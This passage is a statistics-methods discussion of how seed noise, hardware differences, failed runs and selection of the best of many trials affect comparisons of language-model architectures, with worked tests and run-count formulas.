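### What an error bar covers

An error bar can reflect only what varied when someone computed it. The common kinds differ a great deal:

| How the authors got the error bar | What it covers | What it leaves out |
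|---|---|---|
| Resampling the validation text, one run per design | the choice of validation text | every difference between training runs |
| Repeating one seed on one machine | non-deterministic arithmetic | weights, data order, hardware |
| Several seeds, same data order | weights, dropout, arithmetic | data order, hardware |
| Several seeds, new data order each time | weights, data order, dropout, arithmetic | hardware |

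Resampling the validation text needs no extra training and can produce very narrow intervals, but they can be badly misleading. Zhu, Hu and Kozlowski compared ordinary softmax attention with a version that approximates the exponential by straight line segments. They trained both on 2.5 billion tokens with two seeds and measured loss on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles. The approximation was 0.0132 nats worse on one seed (95 per cent interval 0.0091 to 0.0172) and 0.0084 nats better on the other (0.0036 to 0.0130). Both intervals exclude zero, so a study with either seed alone would have found a statistically significant difference, with no sign that the other seed reversed it.

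Keeping the data order fixed also hides whether that order happens to suit one architecture, even when runs are repeated with new initial weights. In Emadi's runs, several sudden jumps in the gradient came at exactly the same training steps across different seeds and architectures, which Emadi attributes to the shared data order.

### Measured seed noise

The most precise measurement comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model of 124 million parameters to a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as possible. In 2026, a participant called djdumpling ran the existing record code ten times. The mean loss was 3.2794, with a standard deviation of 0.00145.

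The table lists this alongside the other measurements. A standard deviation estimated from a few runs is uncertain, so the last column gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true value, assuming the losses are normally distributed.

| Model | Parameters | Training | Runs | Standard deviation (nats) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun record code (djdumpling) | 124M | 1,440 steps | 10 | 0.0014 | 0.0010–0.0026 |
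| Softmax baseline (Zhu, Hu and Kozlowski) | 124M | 100M tokens | 5 | 0.0062 | 0.004–0.018 |
| T5-style baseline (Narang and colleagues) | 223M | 4.3B tokens | 5 | 0.005 | 0.003–0.014 |
| GPT-2-style, new weights and dropout (Thomas) | 163M | 3.3B tokens | 3 | 0.019 | 0.010–0.12 |
| Same, new weights only | 163M | 3.3B tokens | 3 | 0.0085 | 0.004–0.054 |
| Same, new dropout only | 163M | 3.3B tokens | 3 | 0.006 | 0.003–0.039 |
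| Pre-norm, training loss (Emadi) | 774M | 131M tokens | 3 | 0.005 | 0.003–0.032 |

With three runs, the top of the range is twelve times the bottom. Even so, the range for the speedrun does not overlap the range for Thomas's runs with new weights and dropout, although the two models are similar in size. Their training recipes differ in many ways. Thomas's baseline used dropout and a constant learning rate, with no gradient clipping (a cap on the size of each update). Any of these might increase the noise, but no experiment has tested them separately.

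The speedrun suggests more directly that the training recipe affects the noise. When djdumpling's team trained on short sequences first and longer ones later, the standard deviation rose from 0.0014 to 0.0023. A noise figure from one recipe is therefore only a rough guide to the noise in another. A gain of 0.01 nats would be about seven standard deviations in the speedrun before that change, but about half of one in Thomas's runs.

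### Initial weights against later randomness

Thomas tested a series of changes to the training recipe, each with one run, and wanted to know whether the gains were real. The baseline's loss was 3.692. Gradient clipping lowered it by 0.014, and adding biases to the attention matrices by 0.023. Changing only the seed then lowered it by 0.018 in one run and 0.038 in another.

To find the cause, Thomas reset the random number generator just after the model had created its initial weights, so as to vary the weights and the dropout separately. With the weights fixed, two new dropout seeds both gave a loss of 3.681, against the original 3.692. With the dropout seed fixed, three different sets of initial weights gave 3.681, 3.674 and 3.664. Thomas concluded that the initial weights matter quite a lot and that later randomness has little effect.

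Three runs of each are too few to conclude that the weights cause more variation than the dropout. Thomas's published standard deviations are also not comparable with one another, because two of them omit the division by the number of runs. The usual calculation gives 0.0085 for the weights and 0.006 for the dropout. If both sources caused equal variation, three runs of each would still show a gap at least this large in favour of the weights about one time in three.

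The original baseline had the highest loss of all seven distinct runs, whose mean was 3.674. This unlucky baseline made every later recipe change look better by about 0.017 nats. Gradient clipping, for example, reached 3.678, which beat the baseline but was slightly worse than the mean of the seven runs.

### Whether noise falls with size and training length

Zhu, Hu and Kozlowski have some evidence that noise shrinks in longer runs, which would help because most published comparisons use longer runs than the ones people repeat. Their softmax baseline had a standard deviation of 0.0062 nats over five seeds at 100 million tokens. At 2.5 billion tokens, two seeds of the baseline finished only 0.0011 nats apart, and two runs of the line-segment design finished about 0.0003 nats apart. If the standard deviation were still 0.0062, a single pair of runs would finish within 0.0011 nats of each other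 about one time in ten. Two such close pairs would be rarer still, although these pairs are not fully independent because they share their seeds.

However, the short runs trained on WikiText-103, while the long ones trained on FineWeb-Edu, a much larger collection of educational web pages. Another of the team's experiments suggests that this difference in text may matter more than the length. They trained six versions of softmax that compute part of the attention weights at lower numerical precision and should behave almost like the original. On WikiText-103, at 100 million tokens, the gaps from the baseline ranged from −0.018 to +0.005 over three seeds. On FineWeb-Edu, they ranged from −0.0022 to +0.0011 at 250 million tokens, a tenth of the length of the longest runs. Most of the drop in noise had apparently happened by then.

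Two models with nearly the same validation loss can differ more on other text. The two softmax runs that finished 0.0011 apart in validation loss differed by 0.008 nats on WikiText-103 and by 0.016 on Penn Treebank, an older set of mostly newspaper text. A modification tested on text unlike its training data may therefore need a larger margin to show a real improvement.

There is even less evidence about how this variation depends on model size. At similar token counts, Emadi's 774-million-parameter models varied about as much as Zhu, Hu and Kozlowski's 124-million-parameter ones. But Emadi's figure is based on the training loss of three runs, so a severalfold difference could easily go undetected. Zhu, Hu and Kozlowski also trained billion-parameter models, but used one seed for each.

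PolyPythias is better suited to the question, with ten seeds at each size from 14 to 410 million parameters and about 300 billion tokens per run. Van der Wal and colleagues found that training was mostly consistent across seeds. The only two outliers in benchmark accuracy were among the ten runs at the largest size, and both had sudden spikes in their loss. Two runs are too few to show that larger models are more prone to bad seeds, but they are no sign that larger models are safer. Repeated runs of larger models are rare. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten Llama-2 models with 7 billion parameters, which Madaan and colleagues trained in 2024, but the intermediate checkpoints were not public.

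For a billion-parameter model trained on tens of billions of tokens, seed noise could plausibly be 0.001 nats or 0.01 nats, and the disputed gains often fall between those two values.

### Why more seeds do not remove a hardware shift

Zhao and colleagues ran their baseline twice, once on their main accelerators and once on Nvidia A100 chips, and the A100 run's final validation loss was 0.015 nats higher. The model code was the same, but each platform had its own low-level arithmetic routines. The validation set held about 134 million tokens, so sampling error in the text cannot explain a gap of that size.

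A simple model shows why such a gap could be a problem. Write the final loss of one run as

$$L = \mu_{\text{design}} + h_{\text{machine}} + s,$$

where $\mu$ is the typical loss of the design, $h$ is a shift common to every run on that type of machine, and $s$ is the seed's contribution, with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average of $n$ runs on one machine is $\mu + h$ plus an error of about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. With $\sigma = 0.005$, going from one run to 25 reduces that error from 0.005 to 0.001. It does nothing to $h$, because every run in the average contains the same $h$.

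Subtracting the two designs' losses cancels $h$ if both run on the same type of machine, but not if the baseline's result comes from an older run on other chips or from someone else's paper. Even then, $h$ may not cancel if the machine affects the two designs differently. A standard layer often runs on a routine optimised by the chip's manufacturer, while a new layer runs on its inventors' own code. The only direct way to check for such a difference is to repeat the comparison on other hardware.

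Zhao and colleagues compared one run with one run, so it is uncertain whether they saw a fixed shift at all. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. If $\sigma$ is 0.005, a gap of 0.015 or more would occur by chance about 3 per cent of the time, and if $\sigma$ is as large as in Thomas's runs, such a gap would be unremarkable. The paper also lists 32 attention heads for the baseline in its main description but 16 in its account of the A100 run. This is probably a slip, but if it is not, the two runs differed in architecture as well.

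Differences in hardware can also be mistaken for differences in design. Zhu, Hu and Kozlowski trained one of their rounding designs with five seeds, and its final loss was on average 0.013 nats worse than softmax, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.002 to 0.024. The team acknowledge that all five softmax runs used one model of graphics card and all five runs of the new design used another. They later retrained the design on one of those seeds, with slightly different rounding in the code and possibly a different software version, since they had not recorded the original one. Its loss fell by 0.012 nats, from 0.008 above softmax to 0.004 below. One retrained run is not enough to tell which change was responsible, or whether the drop was chance, but it shows that an interval over five seeds can exclude zero without accounting for a source of variation about as large as the effect.

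### When some seeds fail

Emadi's comparison of pre-norm and post-norm shows that runs do not always scatter in a narrow band around a typical value, although everything so far has assumed that they do. Each model had 774 million parameters and 36 layers, and trained for 2,000 steps, with the learning rate rising over the first 500. The losses are training losses averaged over the last 50 steps.

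| | Three seeds | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 4.503, 4.510, 4.513 | 4.509 | 0.005 |
| Post-norm | 4.98, about 7.67, about 7.67 | 6.771 | 1.551 |

Two of the post-norm runs stopped improving after about 250 steps. In those runs, the gradients in the first 34 layers were thousands of times smaller than in the last layer, so most of the network was barely learning. Attention also stayed close to uniform, with each token drawing almost equally on all earlier tokens. The third run trained, but its final loss was 0.47 nats higher than pre-norm's.

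The post-norm mean of 6.77 is at least 0.9 nats from each of the three runs, so it doesn't represent any of them. Nearly all of the standard deviation comes from the gap between the one run that trained and the two that failed. It doesn't measure how much working post-norm models vary, because only one of the three worked.

The usual formulas give misleading answers on such data. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the post-norm mean runs from about 2.9 to 10.6, which includes losses far below any that either design reached. Welch's t-test, the standard test for a difference between two means, gives a p-value of about 0.13, which most readers would consider not significant. Yet pre-norm had the lower loss on every seed, and post-norm failed outright on two.

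Reporting how often a design fails separately from its loss when it trains successfully is more informative. Here two of the three runs failed, so the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 99 per cent, and the loss for successful training comes from a single run. Neither number describes post-norm in general, because Emadi tested only one recipe and only the start of training. A longer warm-up or a lower learning rate might prevent the failures.

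A single run can mislead in either direction here. Post-norm would have looked 0.47 nats worse than pre-norm with one of the three seeds, and about 3.2 nats worse with either of the other two. Rarer failures are easier to miss. If a design fails on one seed in ten, three runs will all succeed 73 per cent of the time, and the reported standard deviation will be small despite the risk of failure. The two spiking runs in PolyPythias suggest that failure rates of roughly this size are realistic even for conventional models. Some models with Dynamic Tanh also collapse on certain seeds, as a later section describes.

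### The argument that variation between runs is harmless

Keller Jordan's *Calibrated Chaos* (2023) argues that much of the variation between runs does not matter in practice. Jordan trained image classifiers many times and found that their accuracy varied noticeably on a fixed test set but would have varied very little on new images from the same source.

Suppose that a randomly chosen run classifies image $i$ correctly with probability $q_i$, and that its errors on different images are independent. Its accuracy on $n$ test images then has variance

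$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i(1-q_i),$$

which shrinks towards zero as the test set grows. One run gets lucky on certain borderline images and another run on different ones, but neither is a better classifier.

Jordan also argues that this variation is inevitable if a collection of runs is well calibrated. In a problem with two classes, if a share $q$ of the runs choose class A for each image in a group, calibration means that A is correct for a share $q$ of the group. A random run is then wrong with probability $2q(1-q)$, and the variance of its choice is $q(1-q)$, half that probability. Summing over a test set of $n$ images gives a variance in accuracy equal to the error rate divided by $2n$. With an error rate of 6 per cent and 10,000 images, the standard deviation is 0.17 percentage points, even though every run is equally good.

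Seed noise in test scores is harmless when choosing among several runs of the same design if the resulting models are equally good. It still matters when comparing two designs with one run each, because the test scores are the only evidence. If two equally good models can differ by 0.2 points on the test set, so can a baseline and a modification that does nothing, and that gap would carry no information about which is better.

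The argument also seems to apply to only a small part of the noise in language-model loss. If the variation came mainly from luck on particular passages, resampling the validation text would reveal nearly all of it. Zhu, Hu and Kozlowski compared 25 attention designs with softmax, using five paired seeds for each. The gap in loss between a design and softmax typically had a standard deviation of about 0.006 nats across seeds. The uncertainty from the finite validation text was about 0.0013 nats, which accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variance. The rest would remain on a much larger validation set, so some seeds do produce slightly better language models than others, and a single run of a new design may have used one of them.

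## How many runs it takes to establish a small difference

When one baseline run is compared with one modified run, seed noise affects both losses, so the gap between them varies more than either loss does. Establishing a gap of a few thousandths of a nat therefore usually takes several runs of each design.

### From seed noise to a number of runs

Suppose both designs have seed noise $\sigma$ and their runs are independent. The variances of independent quantities add, so the difference between two single runs has variance $2\sigma^2$ and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2}$, which is 0.0042 nats for $\sigma = 0.003$ nats. If the modification has no effect, 95 per cent of such comparisons will show a gap of at most 1.96 × 0.0042 = 0.0083 nats in either direction. A gap under about 0.008 nats is therefore unremarkable at this noise level, and a gap of 0.005 nats or more occurs by chance about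 a quarter of the time.

Averaging $n$ runs of each design reduces the standard deviation of the difference to $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. To choose $n$, researchers have to decide how often they are willing to be wrong. The usual choices are a 5 per cent chance of declaring a difference when there is none, and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of size $\Delta$, which statisticians call 80 per cent power. The observed gap has to exceed 1.96 standard deviations to count as significant. For 80 per cent of results to clear that bar, the true gap has to lie another 0.84 standard deviations above it. Setting $\Delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$ and solving for $n$ gives

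$$n = 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2 \text{ runs of each design.}$$

With $\sigma = 0.003$, establishing a true gap of 0.005 nats takes about 6 runs of each design, and establishing a gap of 0.002 takes about 35. Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs needed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies the same formula to reinforcement learning, where it gives 16 seeds per design for a gain of 5 percentage points and 99 for a gain of 2. Those figures imply a standard deviation of about 5 points between runs.

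Measured seed noise in language-model training ranges from about 0.0015 to 0.019 nats, so the number of runs needed depends heavily on the recipe. The table gives this number for each design, rounded up.

| Seed noise (nats) | Gap of 0.01 | Gap of 0.005 | Gap of 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0015 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| 0.003 | 2 | 6 | 36 |
| 0.006 | 6 | 23 | 142 |
| 0.019 | 57 | 227 | 1,417 |

These numbers are slightly too low because the formula assumes $\sigma$ is known. Researchers who estimate it from the same runs need roughly one more run per design, so 7 instead of 6 for the gap of 0.005. A bad estimate of $\sigma$ matters much more. If a small pilot gives an estimate half the true $\sigma$, the formula gives only a quarter of the runs needed.

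It also matters that $n$ is fixed in advance. Testing after every batch of runs and stopping at the first significant result raises the false-positive rate, from 5 to about 14 per cent with five evenly spaced tests. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares a network with memory to one without, avoids this by using a plan file that fixed three pilot seeds and a rule for generating 27 more before any training.

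### Welch's test, and why three runs are so few

Once the runs exist, the standard way to compare two averages is Welch's t-test, which allows the two designs to have different amounts of noise. For means $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$, sample standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ runs,

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_1-\bar{x}_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1+s_2^2/n_2}}.$$

The denominator is itself an estimate. A few runs sometimes land close together by luck, which makes $s$ too small and $t$ too large. The t distribution allows for this by having wider tails than the normal distribution, and its width depends on the degrees of freedom, which for a standard deviation from $n$ runs is $n-1$. (Welch's test combines the two designs' degrees of freedom by a formula of its own, usually to a fractional number.)

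With three runs there are 2 degrees of freedom, and the chance of a value at least as far from zero as $t$ has a simple form:

$$p = 1-\frac{|t|}{\sqrt{t^2+2}}.$$

Under the normal distribution, a $t$ value of at least 3, in either direction, would occur by chance about once in 370 times. With three runs, which give 2 degrees of freedom, it occurs about one time in ten, and $t$ must reach 4.30 rather than 1.96 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The threshold falls to 2.78 with five runs and 2.26 with ten. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, suggests ten seeds as a practical minimum.

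The 2021 re-test by Narang and colleagues included five shortened runs of each variant, which is enough to try this out. The baseline's loss was 2.182 (standard deviation 0.005), and RMSNorm's was 2.167 (standard deviation 0.008). The gap of 0.015 has a standard error of 0.0042, which gives $t = 3.6$ on 6.7 degrees of freedom and a $p$ of about 0.01. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the improvement runs from 0.005 to 0.025 nats.

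GELU, a smooth activation function that replaces the baseline's ReLU, averaged 2.179 with a standard deviation of 0.003. Its gap of 0.003 from the baseline gives $t = 1.15$ and a $p$ of about 0.29, with an interval from −0.003 to 0.009. The five runs cannot distinguish GELU from the baseline, and if the true gain is 0.003, establishing it would take about 30 runs of each. The full-length runs are consistent with these results, since RMSNorm finished 0.017 below the baseline, while GELU and the baseline both finished at 1.838.

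If someone had picked out the RMSNorm result only because it looked good, it would not remain significant after correcting for all the variants in the study. SwiGLU's result would, because its loss of 2.127 gives a $t$ of 21, which is too large to be explained by any plausible number of comparisons.

With enough seeds, any nonzero difference becomes statistically significant, so significance alone is a poor guide to whether a difference matters. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, propose also estimating the probability that one design beats the other in a single run. If the measured means and standard deviations are accurate, RMSNorm would beat the baseline in about 94 per cent of single-run comparisons, and GELU would beat it in about 70 per cent. A single-run win for GELU is therefore weak evidence that it is better,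 even if it really is.

### The 2026 re-test with a t distribution

Zhao and colleagues judged most of their modifications by the z-scores of single runs. They calculated those scores with a baseline standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points, which they call conservative because it is the largest of the three they measured. But they estimated it from only three runs, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.11 to 1.3 points. They took their p-values from the normal distribution, which doesn't account for this uncertainty.

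Psychologists meet the same problem when they compare one patient with a handful of healthy volunteers. *A taste for words and sounds*, a case report on a person who experiences tastes on hearing words, uses a test by Crawford and Howell for this purpose and warns that z-scores exaggerate how unusual the single case is. For one run against a baseline with three, the test is

$$t = \frac{\text{gap}}{s\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{3}}} = \frac{z}{1.155}$$

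on 2 degrees of freedom. The 1 under the root stands for the noise in the single run and the ⅓ for the noise in the baseline's average. Applied to the published z-scores, it gives the following. The corrected columns multiply $p$ by 19, the number of tests, and stop at 1.

| Modification | z | Corrected p, normal | t | p, 2 degrees of freedom | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | +4.47 | 0.00015 | +3.87 | 0.06 | 1 |
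| HybridNorm | +3.19 | 0.027 | +2.76 | 0.11 | 1 |
| QK-norm | +2.51 | 0.23 | +2.17 | 0.16 | 1 |
| LayerScale | −4.42 | 0.00018 | −3.83 | 0.06 | 1 |
| Hyper-Connections | −9.79 | below 0.0001 | −8.48 | 0.014 | 0.26 |
| Attention Residuals | −29.47 | below 0.0001 | −25.5 | 0.0015 | 0.03 |
| SSMax | −29.94 | below 0.0001 | −25.9 | 0.0015 | 0.03 |
| Sigmoid attention | −77.68 | below 0.0001 | −67.3 | 0.0002 | 0.004 |

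None of the six apparent improvements reaches even the uncorrected 5 per cent level. Only the three largest failures survive the correction.

Softpick's three seeds are better evidence than its single-run score. Welch's test comparing its three runs with three baseline runs gives $p = 0.0053$, or 0.10 after multiplying by 19 to correct for multiple comparisons, so by this calculation no improvement is statistically significant. Zhao and colleagues argue that the test needs no correction because it concerns one design, regardless of how many others they tried. That would be right if they had chosen Softpick beforehand, but they repeated it because it was the strongest design of its kind, and the three runs include the score that led them to choose it. Without that score, the two new seeds still beat the baseline, with a $p$ of about 0.016.

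The conclusion also depends on how one estimates the noise. The team measured standard deviations of 0.21 points for the baseline, 0.15 for QK-norm and 0.13 for Softpick. These figures are consistent with all three designs being equally noisy. Under that assumption, one can pool the figures into a single estimate of 0.17 points with 6 degrees of freedom, which gives a corrected $p$ of about 0.01 for Softpick's three-seed result and 0.25 for HybridNorm's. The gain from the re-test's version of Softpick is therefore probably real, but HybridNorm's is unproven on either calculation.

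Zhao and colleagues also resampled their baseline seeds 10,000 times, a procedure known as the bootstrap, and the baseline's average never reached Softpick's. This adds almost no evidence, because every Softpick seed had scored above every baseline seed, and no resample's average can exceed the best baseline score. If the two designs were equally good, all three Softpick runs would still beat all three baseline runs 5% of the time. Three scores can also form only ten different samples of three, however often they are resampled. Krishnamachari warns against using the bootstrap with fewer than about eight runs for this kind of reason, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that its intervals are too narrow with three.

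### How to show that two designs are equally good

A large $p$ does not show that a modification makes no difference. GELU's result ($p = 0.29$) is consistent with no gain, but also with a gain of 0.009 nats, which many papers would report as an improvement. A claim of parity, such as DyT matching RMSNorm, needs an equivalence test.

Researchers choose a margin $m$, the largest difference they consider negligible. They then run two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that the true difference is at least $m$ and one of the hypothesis that it is at most $-m$. If both tests reject their hypotheses at the 5 per cent level, the designs are equivalent within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely between $-m$ and $+m$. Krishnamachari recommends the stricter 95 per cent interval.

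Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) use such a test in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*. Their design inserts an extra position after every token, so that one position stores information for later use and the other makes the prediction. To find out why this helps, they built two controls with the same extra positions. Delayed State makes a single position do both jobs, while 2x Memory keeps the contents of every position available for the rest of the text. They trained these three designs and a standard transformer on three seeds each, with 131 million parameters and 10 billion tokens.

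The new design's loss was 0.050 nats below the standard transformer's, 0.015 below Delayed State's and 0.016 below 2x Memory's, each with a one-sided $p$ under 0.005. The reported t values imply a seed noise of about 0.0025 to 0.003 nats. The two controls differed by only about 0.001 nats, and an equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 gave $p = 0.0034$, so doubling the memory gave at most a small advantage over Delayed State.

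How informative such a result is depends on the margin. At 10 billion tokens, lowering the loss by 0.01 nats takes about 6 per cent more training data under the refitted Chinchilla formula, so two designs can count as equivalent and still differ by an amount that other papers present as an improvement. Monea and colleagues justify their margin by pointing out that it is smaller than the gaps they had measured between designs. Krishnamachari advises fixing the margin before seeing the data and tying it to something of practical importance.

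A tighter margin requires more runs. If the designs are truly identical, an 80 per cent chance of showing equivalence within a margin $m$ requires $17.1(\sigma/m)^2$ runs of each. For $\sigma = 0.003$ that is 7 runs for a margin of 0.005 and 39 for a margin of 0.002, both slightly more than are needed to detect a difference of the same size. With three runs each, the 90 per cent interval would typically extend just over 0.005 nats either side of the observed difference, so equivalence within 0.005 could not be established even if the two averages were identical.

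### When paired runs need fewer seeds

Paired runs can reduce the cost. The researcher trains both designs on the first seed, both on the second and so on, then analyses the difference within each pair. If the two designs' losses have correlation $\rho$ across seeds, the paired differences have standard deviation

$$s_D = \sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)},$$

and the number of pairs needed is $7.85\,(s_D/\Delta)^2$. A correlation of zero gives the same answer as before, and a correlation of 0.5 halves it. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025), which studies simulated economies with learning agents, proves that the saving depends on this shared variation. With a negative correlation, pairing makes things worse.

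Two architectures trained with the same seed may not share much of their noise. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured the noise of a 300-million-parameter model, using five runs for each way of varying the seed. The standard deviation was 0.0082 nats when both the initial weights and the data order changed, 0.0076 when only the weights changed and 0.0072 when only the order changed. Fixing the data order thus removed about 14 per cent of the variance, and fixing the weights about 23 per cent. Five runs are too few to estimate these shares precisely, but the pattern makes sense. Training amplifies small differences, so one source of randomness is enough to produce most of the variation. A change of architecture can likewise make two runs diverge, even when everything else is the same.

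More encouragingly, the gaps in Zhu, Hu and Kozlowski's paired comparisons had a spread of about 0.006 nats. Independent runs would have given a spread of about 0.009, which suggests that the losses of paired runs had a correlation near 0.5. The main results of Monea and colleagues suggest a higher correlation. They trained each design once at five model sizes, with matched seeds, and the new design beat Delayed State by 0.021, 0.019, 0.020, 0.021 and 0.020 nats. The standard deviation of these gaps is below 0.001. It would have been about 0.004 if the runs had been independent and as noisy as those in the three-seed experiment. However, the main runs were twice as long, which may also have reduced the noise.

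Pairing had a good chance of working there because the two designs have identical weight matrices and differ only in which positions they attend to and keep. Other modifications can break the pairing. If the new design has matrices of a different shape, the same seed cannot give both models the same initial weights. If the new layer draws extra random numbers when the model is created, every layer created after it gets different weights, and the data order also changes if it comes from the same random number generator. Krishnamachari's remedy for simulations also applies here. It generates the shared randomness once, gives it to both designs, and uses a separate generator for whatever is specific to one of them. Replacing LayerNorm with RMSNorm doesn't break the pairing, because the learned scale starts at one and needs no random numbers.

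Paired runs also need a paired analysis. In *Geometry-Guided Layerwise FFN Width Allocation in Transformers*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026) trained 440-million-parameter models that give some feed-forward layers more width than others. Over five paired seeds, their best design averaged 3.430 nats (standard deviation 0.023), against 3.449 (0.022) for uniform width. A test that treats the runs as independent gives a $p$ of about 0.22 for this gap of 0.019. A paired test would find the gap significant only if the correlation between paired runs exceeded about 0.77. The paper omits the standard deviation of the paired differences, so readers can't tell from the published table whether the gap is significant, and Mudarisov and colleagues explicitly decline to claim a statistically established gain.

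Pairing also reduces the degrees of freedom, which matters when there are very few seeds. Three pairs leave 2 degrees of freedom, while three independent runs of each design leave up to 4, so pairing typically helps only if the correlation between paired runs is above about 0.6. With five pairs, this threshold falls to about 0.3.

Sharing randomness within a pair is compatible with Bouthillier and colleagues' recommendation to vary as many sources of randomness as possible, provided that each new pair gets new weights and a new data order. If all the repeats share one data order, their errors are correlated. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, give the variance of an average of $K$ correlated results, each with variance $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\tau$, as

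$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K}+\frac{K-1}{K}\,\tau.$$

The second term does not shrink as $K$ grows. If the data order accounts for 14 per cent of the variance, even an unlimited number of runs on one order would measure a design's average loss no more precisely than about seven runs on different orders. As with a hardware shift, the shared error cancels in a comparison only if it affects both designs equally.

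### What to do when repeats cost too much

The usual objection to repeating runs is the amount of compute required. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether a language model benefits from training on artificial sequences before ordinary text. Its 3-billion-parameter experiments alone used about 1.07 trillion tokens, and repeating all of them several times was not feasible. Monea and colleagues say much the same about their larger models.

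Both teams did measure the noise, however. The pre-pretraining study repeated one large configuration, the one its conclusions most depended on, with new initial weights and a new data order each time. The main effect held up, but the effect on BLiMP, a test of grammar, ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points across seeds. Monea and colleagues repeated runs only on a small model and trained each large model once.

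Repeating only the baseline takes even less compute, and the same baseline runs serve for every modification tested against them. With $k$ baseline runs and one modified run, the gap has to exceed $t\,s\sqrt{1+1/k}$ to be significant. This threshold is 5.0 standard deviations for three baseline runs, 3.0 for five and 2.4 for ten. Going from three runs to five is therefore well worth the extra compute. Going beyond ten helps little, because the noise in the single modified run remains and the threshold cannot fall below 1.96.

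Borrowing a noise estimate in this way assumes that the modification is as noisy as the baseline. That can be badly wrong, as with Emadi's three post-norm models, of which one trained and two failed. Using an estimate from a smaller model or a shorter run also assumes that noise does not grow with model size or run length, and there is little evidence on the effect of size. If the borrowed estimate is half the true noise, a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5 per cent has an actual rate of about 33 per cent.

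Readers can check a single-run result by calculating how much seed noise would make it insignificant. A gap between two single runs stops being significant once the noise exceeds the gap divided by 2.77. At 1.7 billion parameters, Monea and colleagues' design beat the standard transformer by 0.068 nats, which would remain significant with noise of up to 0.025, at least eight times what they measured in the small model. Its lead of 0.020 over Delayed State would remain significant with noise of up to 0.007. A single-run gain of 0.01 nats stops being significant once the noise exceeds 0.0036, and most recipes with published repeated runs are noisier than that.

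## Why the best result out of many trials is overstated

The tests described so far assume that a team chose one design in advance and compared it with the baseline. But teams often try several designs and report the best one. The best score tends to be partly due to luck, so it overstates how well that design would do in another run. Statisticians call this selection bias, and its size depends on the seed noise and the number of trials.

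### How lucky the winner is

Suppose a team tries twenty modifications that have no effect at all and trains each once, with seed noise of 0.003 nats. The twenty losses scatter around the baseline's true average, and the lowest of them usually lies well below it. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Lottery*, give a formula for the expected best of $J$ such results. For a loss, where lower is better, it becomes

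$$E[\text{best}] = \mu - \sigma c_J,$$

where $\mu$ is the average, $\sigma$ is the seed noise and $c_J$ is the expected largest of $J$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For twenty draws $c_J$ is 1.87, so the best run should finish about 0.0056 nats below the average. In the billion-parameter example from earlier, that would look like a gain worth 4 per cent more training data, from a layer that does nothing.

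| Useless designs tried | Expected gain of the best (nats) | Chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.0035 | 23% |
| 20 | 0.0056 | 64% |
| 100 | 0.0075 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.0097 | nearly 100% |

The last column is the chance of at least one false positive in $m$ independent tests, $1 - 0.95^m$. For the 19 modifications that Zhao and colleagues tested, it would be 62 per cent. Their tests were not independent, because all the designs shared a baseline, so false positives tend to occur together. That lowers the chance of getting at least one, but the average number of false positives is still 0.95.

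Selection also exaggerates the gains of designs that do work. Suppose the true gains of different designs vary around zero with standard deviation $\tau$, and the team knows the baseline's average loss precisely. The best estimate of a design's true gain is then its observed gain multiplied by $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$. With $\tau = 0.002$ and $\sigma = 0.003$, this factor is 0.31, so for an observed gain of 0.006 nats, the estimated true gain is about 0.002 nats.

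### Correcting for the number of tests

Zhao and colleagues used the simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction. It keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5 per cent, but it misses many real gains.

Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure is more lenient. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results that a team declares significant. The team sorts its $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

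$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05,$$

and declares the first $k$ results significant.

The two methods can give very different results. With the normal-distribution p-values that Zhao and colleagues used, Bonferroni keeps only two improvements as significant, Softpick and HybridNorm, while Benjamini–Hochberg keeps all six. Selective Attention has the twelfth-smallest p-value, about 0.030, and the threshold at that rank is 0.032. It passes only because six of the twelve smallest p-values belong to designs that did much worse than the baseline, which loosens the threshold. If the procedure tests only for gains, at the 2.5 per cent level, Benjamini–Hochberg also keeps just Softpick and HybridNorm.

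Neither correction helps if the p-values are wrong. When the test accounts for the standard deviation being estimated from three runs, as in the previous section, no improvements remain significant under either method, but the same three failures do. Benjamini–Hochberg suits choosing candidates for further runs, where a few false positives do little harm. Bonferroni is safer for claiming that one particular layer is better.

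### Re-running only the winner

A correction for multiple comparisons changes the threshold for significance, but the winner's measured gain is still too large. Training the winner again on fresh seeds gives an unbiased estimate of the gain. In the example with twenty useless designs, the winner's first run overstates its gain by about 0.0056 nats, but its new runs have an expected gain of zero because they were not used to choose it.

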